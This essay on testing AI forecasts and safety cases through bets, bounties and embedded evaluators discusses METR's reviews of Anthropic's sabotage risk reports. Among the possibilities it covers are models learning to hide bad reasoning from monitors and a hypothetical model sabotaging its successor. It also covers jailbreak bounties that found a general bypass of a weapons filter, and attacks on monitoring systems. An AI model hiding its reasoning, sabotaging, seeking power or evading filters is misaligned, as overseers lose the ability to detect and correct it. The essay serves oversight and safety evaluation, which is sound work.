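The simplest way to test a forecast against what happens is to bet on it. The AI Futures Project had confirmed two bets within weeks of publishing AI 2027. Diego Basch bet $100 against $100 that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with the technology executive Guillermo Rauch as judge. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than a scenario Kokotajlo had written in 2021. Kulveit pays $800 if he is wrong as of April 2028 and receives $100 if he is right, so he loses money on average if his chance of being wrong is above one in nine. The judges for his bet will come from a list of three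 named people and the three best AI systems at that time.

A bet like Kulveit's needs a judge named in advance, because "more accurate" is a matter of opinion. Most of the bets that readers offered depended on whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028. The authors did not want to make that bet repeatedly, so they asked for conditional bets, such as on what would happen if it did. A bet also rewards the right conclusion whatever the reasoning, so someone who proved in 2025 that the 10% was arbitrary could still lose to the authors in 2028.

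Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters much sooner because it doesn't wait for the outcome. The organiser splits them into two groups that can't talk to each other, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Suppose the question is the chance that AI will automate all coding by 2035, and each person gets $100 minus $1 for every percentage point of difference. Someone who says 60% when the other group's median is 40% earns $80. Neither group knows the other's forecasts, but both have the same evidence, so the best guess at the other group's median is usually the forecast that a careful reading of the evidence supports.

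*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2021 experiment in which Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to forecast without a scoring rule, to earn money for accuracy once the answer was known, or to earn money under reciprocal scoring. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than no scoring. Its forecasts were slightly less accurate than those scored against the real answer, but the difference could easily have been chance, and the two groups worked for about as long and consulted about as many sources. A second study used reciprocal scoring on a question whose answer nobody could observe, so it demonstrates the procedure but doesn't show that the forecasts were right.

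Reciprocal scoring is badly suited to critics because it pays forecasters for predicting another group's answer. Suppose a forecaster has spotted a flaw that everyone else missed, and thinks the true chance is 10% but expects the other group to say 40%. Saying 10% would earn $70, and saying 40% would earn $100. A sponsor should therefore use reciprocal scoring to get careful estimates from a panel, and pay critics according to how far they move those estimates. For example, half of a panel of 40 could read only the forecast, while the other half also reads the critique and the author's reply. If the medians are 35% and 25%, the critique moved the estimate by ten points. The panel's time might cost $8,000 at two hours each, and small differences could be chance, so this makes sense only for a large prize.

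Another option is to bet on whether a panel will change its mind. In 2024 Scott Alexander made such a bet with one or more believers in the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. They bet on whether evidence from the next two years would shift polls of superforecasters, who favoured a natural origin, towards the laboratory theory. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* (2026) that the latest poll favoured a natural origin about as strongly as before, and that he had won $250,000. Peter Miller, who had won the Rootclaim debate, also took part and won a similar amount. Alexander had kept the terms secret to avoid influencing the result.

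The bet paid out on time, although nobody may ever know where the virus came from. Alexander admits that he was betting at least as much on human nature as on the virus's origin. He thought that decisive evidence rarely appears four to six years after an event, and that people rarely change their minds without it. Someone who privately believed the laboratory theory could therefore have taken his side and won.

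Opinions about AI change much faster, so a similar bet on an AI forecast would test more than stubbornness. The result would depend heavily on the date of the poll, though. A critic who bet in April 2025 that Kokotajlo's median for AGI would move back by at least two years would have won with a poll in January 2026 and lost with one in April. Averaging several polls would reduce the role of luck. The sponsor should also fix the panel's membership and the question's wording at the start, and keep the bettors away from the panel.

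Prizes for comments are cheaper and can be awarded without knowing the answer to the forecasting question. In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, published two AI scenarios as alternatives to a race for AGI. One relies on powerful tools that don't act on their own, the other on decentralised, defensive technology. The institute put questions about the scenarios' milestones on Metaculus and offered a total of $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments. In a contest with the research organisation RAND that year, Metaculus (2025) set aside $7,000 for accurate forecasts and $3,000 for comments, which judges assessed on criteria such as clarity, substance and usefulness to decision-makers.

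Paying for comments gets people to write down reasons that a probability alone doesn't show, and it pays them within months. But a judge looking for thoughtful comments may prefer a well-written summary to a blunt report that a formula is wrong. A sponsor who wants to find errors could reserve half the money for comments that name an input, give evidence for a different value and show how far the change moves the predicted date.

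## Testing safety arguments

Events expose many wrong forecasts within a few years, but a wrong safety argument can go unnoticed until the AI system does the harm its developer had ruled out. Finding a mistake early is therefore worth more in a safety argument than in a forecast. Safety arguments are also easier to check, because their authors often set out each step separately.

### How a safety case fits together

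Safety engineers already write safety cases for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case starts with a top claim, usually that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers split this claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence supports a sub-claim, or why the sub-claims together support the top claim. A defeater is a possible reason that one of these arguments fails.

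In an invented example, a company wants to release an AI model that is good at hacking. The company's main safety claim is that the model will help fewer than five people a year carry out a serious cyberattack. It expects 1,000 people a year to try. A filter stops 98% of them, leaving 20, and staff who monitor the model's use stop 90% of those, leaving two.

| Link in the case | Evidence | Possible defeater | Who could earn money by testing it |
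|---|---|---|---|
| The filter stops 98% of people who try | Hired testers got through in 10 of 500 attempts | Outsiders get through far more often | Anyone, through an open bounty |
| Staff stop 90% of those who get past the filter | Internal logs | The logs list only the people whom staff noticed | A reviewer with access to the logs |
| Nobody can steal the model and run it without safeguards | A security audit | The audit missed a flaw | Bug hunters, through a software bounty |
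| Attackers must beat both the filter and the staff, so the company multiplies the two rates | The company's reasoning | Whatever fools the filter also fools the staff | Anyone, if the company publishes the argument |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts defeaters by what they challenge. If outsiders got past the filter 10% of the time, that would rebut the first claim, and ten attackers a year would succeed instead of two. If the hired testers were beginners, that would undermine the evidence, though the filter might still be as good as the company thinks. If whatever fools the filter usually fools the staff too, that would undercut the argument. For example, if staff stopped only 10% of the people who got past the filter, 18 attackers a year would succeed, even if the filter worked as well as the company said.

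The company can list defeaters itself. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists at least 17 for a case about a company called RobotCorp and leaves some unresolved. One unresolved defeater is that working with AI agents may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee, and no further evidence could settle this. A sponsor should publish such a list before offering a bounty, for the same reason it should publish known errors.

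Many of RobotCorp's defeaters would refute its safety case if the case rested only on the AI being too weak to do harm. They matter less because the company also restricts and monitors the AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would start by arguing that their AI was too weak to do harm, and would have to abandon that argument as AI improved. Outsiders can test some safeguards, but monitoring happens inside the company.

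A critic should also look at what a case leaves out. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which covers cyberattacks, marks some claims as out of scope although a full case would need them. A bounty limited to in-scope claims would pay nothing for disproving one of the others.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

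| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build very capable AI that makes plans and understands what power would let it do | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of the AI in use seeks power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
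| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%. This format makes criticism easy to assess, because a critic who persuaded him to raise his probability for the third premise from 40% to 80% would double the overall estimate.

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft. Carlsmith published comments from 12 reviewers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, along with some replies and a table of the reviewers' probabilities. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the total probability above 77%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 65%. The philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Wallace were close to Carlsmith, at 3.5% and 2%. David Thorstad, who later criticised Open Philanthropy's essay contest,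 put it at 0.00002%.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called Carlsmith's 5% estimate of the risk much too low. He also objected to splitting the risk into steps that must all happen, when there may be many separate routes to disaster. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a modest total even when each step is likely. For example, six steps at 90% each come to 53%. Another reviewer similarly complained that the premises cover how a catastrophe might happen but not what it would take to make one very unlikely. Both reviewers objected to the framing, which a bounty on the six premises would not have covered.

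About a year after releasing the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, though it is hard to tell how much the reviews influenced him. The reviews did show readers how little the reviewers agreed, which a bounty would have done badly. Soares thought the estimate was too low and Thorstad thought it was too high, so both could have claimed the reward for finding a serious error, and a judge could only have paid whichever one they already found more convincing.

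### Contests for critiques of alignment plans

AI-Plans, a website that collects plans for making advanced AI behave as intended, has run several small contests called critique-a-thons. The August 2023 contest lasted ten days and had a $500 prize fund, and another offered $1,000. Participants in one contest wrote and refined more than 40 critiques, and the organisers then asked on LessWrong for people to judge them. In December 2023 the judges read the critiques without knowing who wrote them.

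The December rules offered prizes to whoever added the most critiques, not counting any that voters had scored below zero. This rewards quantity, as a flat fee per error does. One entry pointed out that a plan to use a weaker AI model to train a stronger one resembled an earlier method and shared some of its weaknesses. That may well be right, but it gives little to act on. Even $1,000 spread over 40 critiques is only $25 each, so it would be unfair to expect much more.

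A bigger problem is how AI-Plans scores plans. It adds up the scores of a plan's strengths and subtracts the scores of its vulnerabilities, according to the project's page on Manifund, a website for funding such projects. A plan with ten popular strengths and one fatal flaw would therefore score well. Authors can choose critiques to address and post a new version of their plan. It is unclear whether any AI company has changed a plan because of these contests, which probably did more to train new critics than to test the plans.

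### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's AI models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Their case for Claude Opus 4 rested on three general claims: the model was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

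METR reviewed a draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for more than two months and saw the parts that Anthropic kept from the public. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) classes an issue as minor if it is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant if it casts real doubt on a claim but leaves the conclusion standing, and critical if it probably affects the conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant issues, mainly because Anthropic had revised its report or answered METR's questions. METR found no critical issues and agreed that the risk was low.

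The most useful discovery came from a routine question about how Anthropic trained its models. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff read it for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes a model for revealing such reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, and Anthropic replied that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The report's writers had not known about the mistake, and nobody outside the company could have found it.

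A second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised that report too, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR remained uncertain about one of the report's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

METR also criticised Anthropic's evidence that the model could not do a junior researcher's job. The report stated that none of 16 staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but three had at first called this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. METR took the original answers from the system card, which Anthropic publishes with each model. Anyone could have found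 this problem by comparing the two public documents, and a bounty of a few thousand dollars might have been enough to get somebody to do it.

### Bounties on AI safeguards

AI companies already pay strangers to get past their models' safeguards. Each of these bounties tests one empirical premise, like the one in the first row of the invented case.

Anthropic ran two such tests of a filter designed to stop its models from helping people make dangerous weapons. In the first, in 2024, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a single method that would work on every forbidden question. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for such a method, but nobody found one. That version of the filter also refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version online for about a week. An estimated 3,700 hours of attempts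 by 339 people followed, and four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a general method. Anthropic paid out $55,000, or about $15 for each hour participants spent. OpenAI held a contest for flaws in a model that anyone can download. Durner, who took part, reports more than 600 entries.

In the invented case, a single break would change little, because the company already expects 20 people a year to get past the filter. A method that anyone could copy would be far worse, because if all 1,000 people used it, 100 attackers would succeed even with staff stopping 90%. A bounty should therefore pay mostly for how easily other people could repeat the break. The top claim fails once 5% of people get past the filter, so finding that the true rate is 3% would correct the estimate without changing the conclusion.

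If nobody breaks the filter, the company has learned about only one part of its safety argument. Staff may still miss most of the people who get through, thieves may still copy the model, and the figure of 1,000 attackers may be wrong. Anthropic's second test also shows that a pass can stop being informative within months, since both the filter and the people testing it had changed in that time.

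Testing how an AI company's staff monitor its systems requires someone with inside access. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

An open bounty covers only the public part of a safety case, and this limit matters more for some safety cases than others. Anthropic removed five passages from the public report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR wrote that they had little influence on its conclusions. An outsider could have checked most of the reasoning from the published text.

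Later in 2026, much more depended on evidence that was not public. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A checker who had only the public report might have suspected this but could not have proved it.

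METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could therefore publish its main conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. Anthropic said the information could help other companies develop AI faster. That reason is plausible, and it would apply to nearly anything that shows how quickly a company is progressing.

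The assessment also took far more work than a bounty could pay for. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff time equaled about two and a half people working full-time for more than 11 weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $110,000. A checker with a 5% chance of being paid would need a $2.2 million bounty to break even on the same work.

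### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 AI companies began to let outside evaluators work on their premises. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research group) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of AI models). Apollo has described its terms in the most detail.

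| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment, office space and internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information. In the November assessment, METR could say that this had happened and whether its findings depended on what was missing | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |
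| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions | Apollo will publish two reports. It can't use what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Anthropic's terms for outside review have improved quickly. In March, the company could still have blocked METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, although it only asked for one minor point to be reworded. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given up that veto.

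OpenAI's terms are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour only in the company's largest run of one type of training, though it can set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The rule on staff conversations could matter most in practice. If an employee tells Apollo that a safety test was badly run and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal but perhaps not what the employee said.

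Apollo's plan for OpenAI resembles a bounty on a safety case in that Apollo will test four specific claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers and that staff could detect a model that planned to. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this design, in which the developer states its safety claims and the evaluator tries to confirm or refute them. Readers can then see which claims nobody has tested.

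### Whether evaluators should earn a bonus

ERROR pays its checkers more when they find serious errors. A sponsor might want to pay evaluators inside an AI company the same way, but a letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations rules this out. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks evaluators not to accept any payment or reward that depends on what they find.

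A bonus for finding problems would give evaluators a reason to keep looking after the obvious checks. It would also make a clean report more convincing, because the evaluators would have earned more by finding problems. But it would make a report that a model is dangerous easier to dismiss, and those are the reports readers most need to trust. Rating the severity of an issue also takes judgement, and an evaluator who earned $50,000 for each critical issue would be tempted to rate some significant ones as critical. Company staff might be less open with someone who profits from their mistakes.

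For evaluators with inside access, a fixed fee or a grant is better than a bounty or prize. A sponsor can find out how hard they look by planting a problem, just as it can plant errors in a review copy. Anthropic has tested human and AI auditors on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave, and the auditors found the misbehaviour. METR pointed out that the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, so the test showed little about subtler problems. A sponsor would need to plant problems that are harder to find.

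Bonuses fit better outside the company. An independent fund could offer $10,000 to anyone who finds a serious error in the published part of a safety case that the company and its evaluators missed. Such a bounty might have led someone to find the problem with the staff survey before METR did, and it would not affect the evaluators' pay.

### Objections to paying for these tests

Critics often point out that the company under review has power over its reviewers. METR avoids the most obvious form of this problem because it runs on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. But METR still needs companies to grant it access, and a company can stop inviting an evaluator that embarrasses it. A possible acquisition can also put pressure on an evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying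 Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for several evaluators at each company and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Neither measure would give evaluators a right of access, which probably only a law could do.

Another worry is that people paid to find faults will exaggerate them. The best protection is to let the company respond before anyone publishes. METR was concerned that Anthropic's training tasks might have rewarded models for seeking power, and first rated the issue significant. It downgraded the issue to minor after Anthropic shared the results of further checks. A company can abuse this stage by arguing until the critic gives up, so it is worth copying METR, which publishes both its first review and its updated one.

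The hardest objection is that some safety arguments fail only after the AI is in use. METR agreed with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6, but METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In a May review of another Anthropic report, about AI that automates research, METR thought it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but that evidence from after the release changed its view. In both cases, METR relied partly on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

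Waiting for such evidence is reasonable when the possible harm is small, but reckless when it is irreversible. A company can reduce the danger by releasing a model in stages and stating before each stage which observations would defeat the safety case. Safety engineers already update a case throughout a system's life, so the company could also reopen the bounty after each incident. But some of the worst failures could happen before any release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a model that sabotages its successor while still in internal use. A bounty that opens on release day would be too late to prevent this sabotage.
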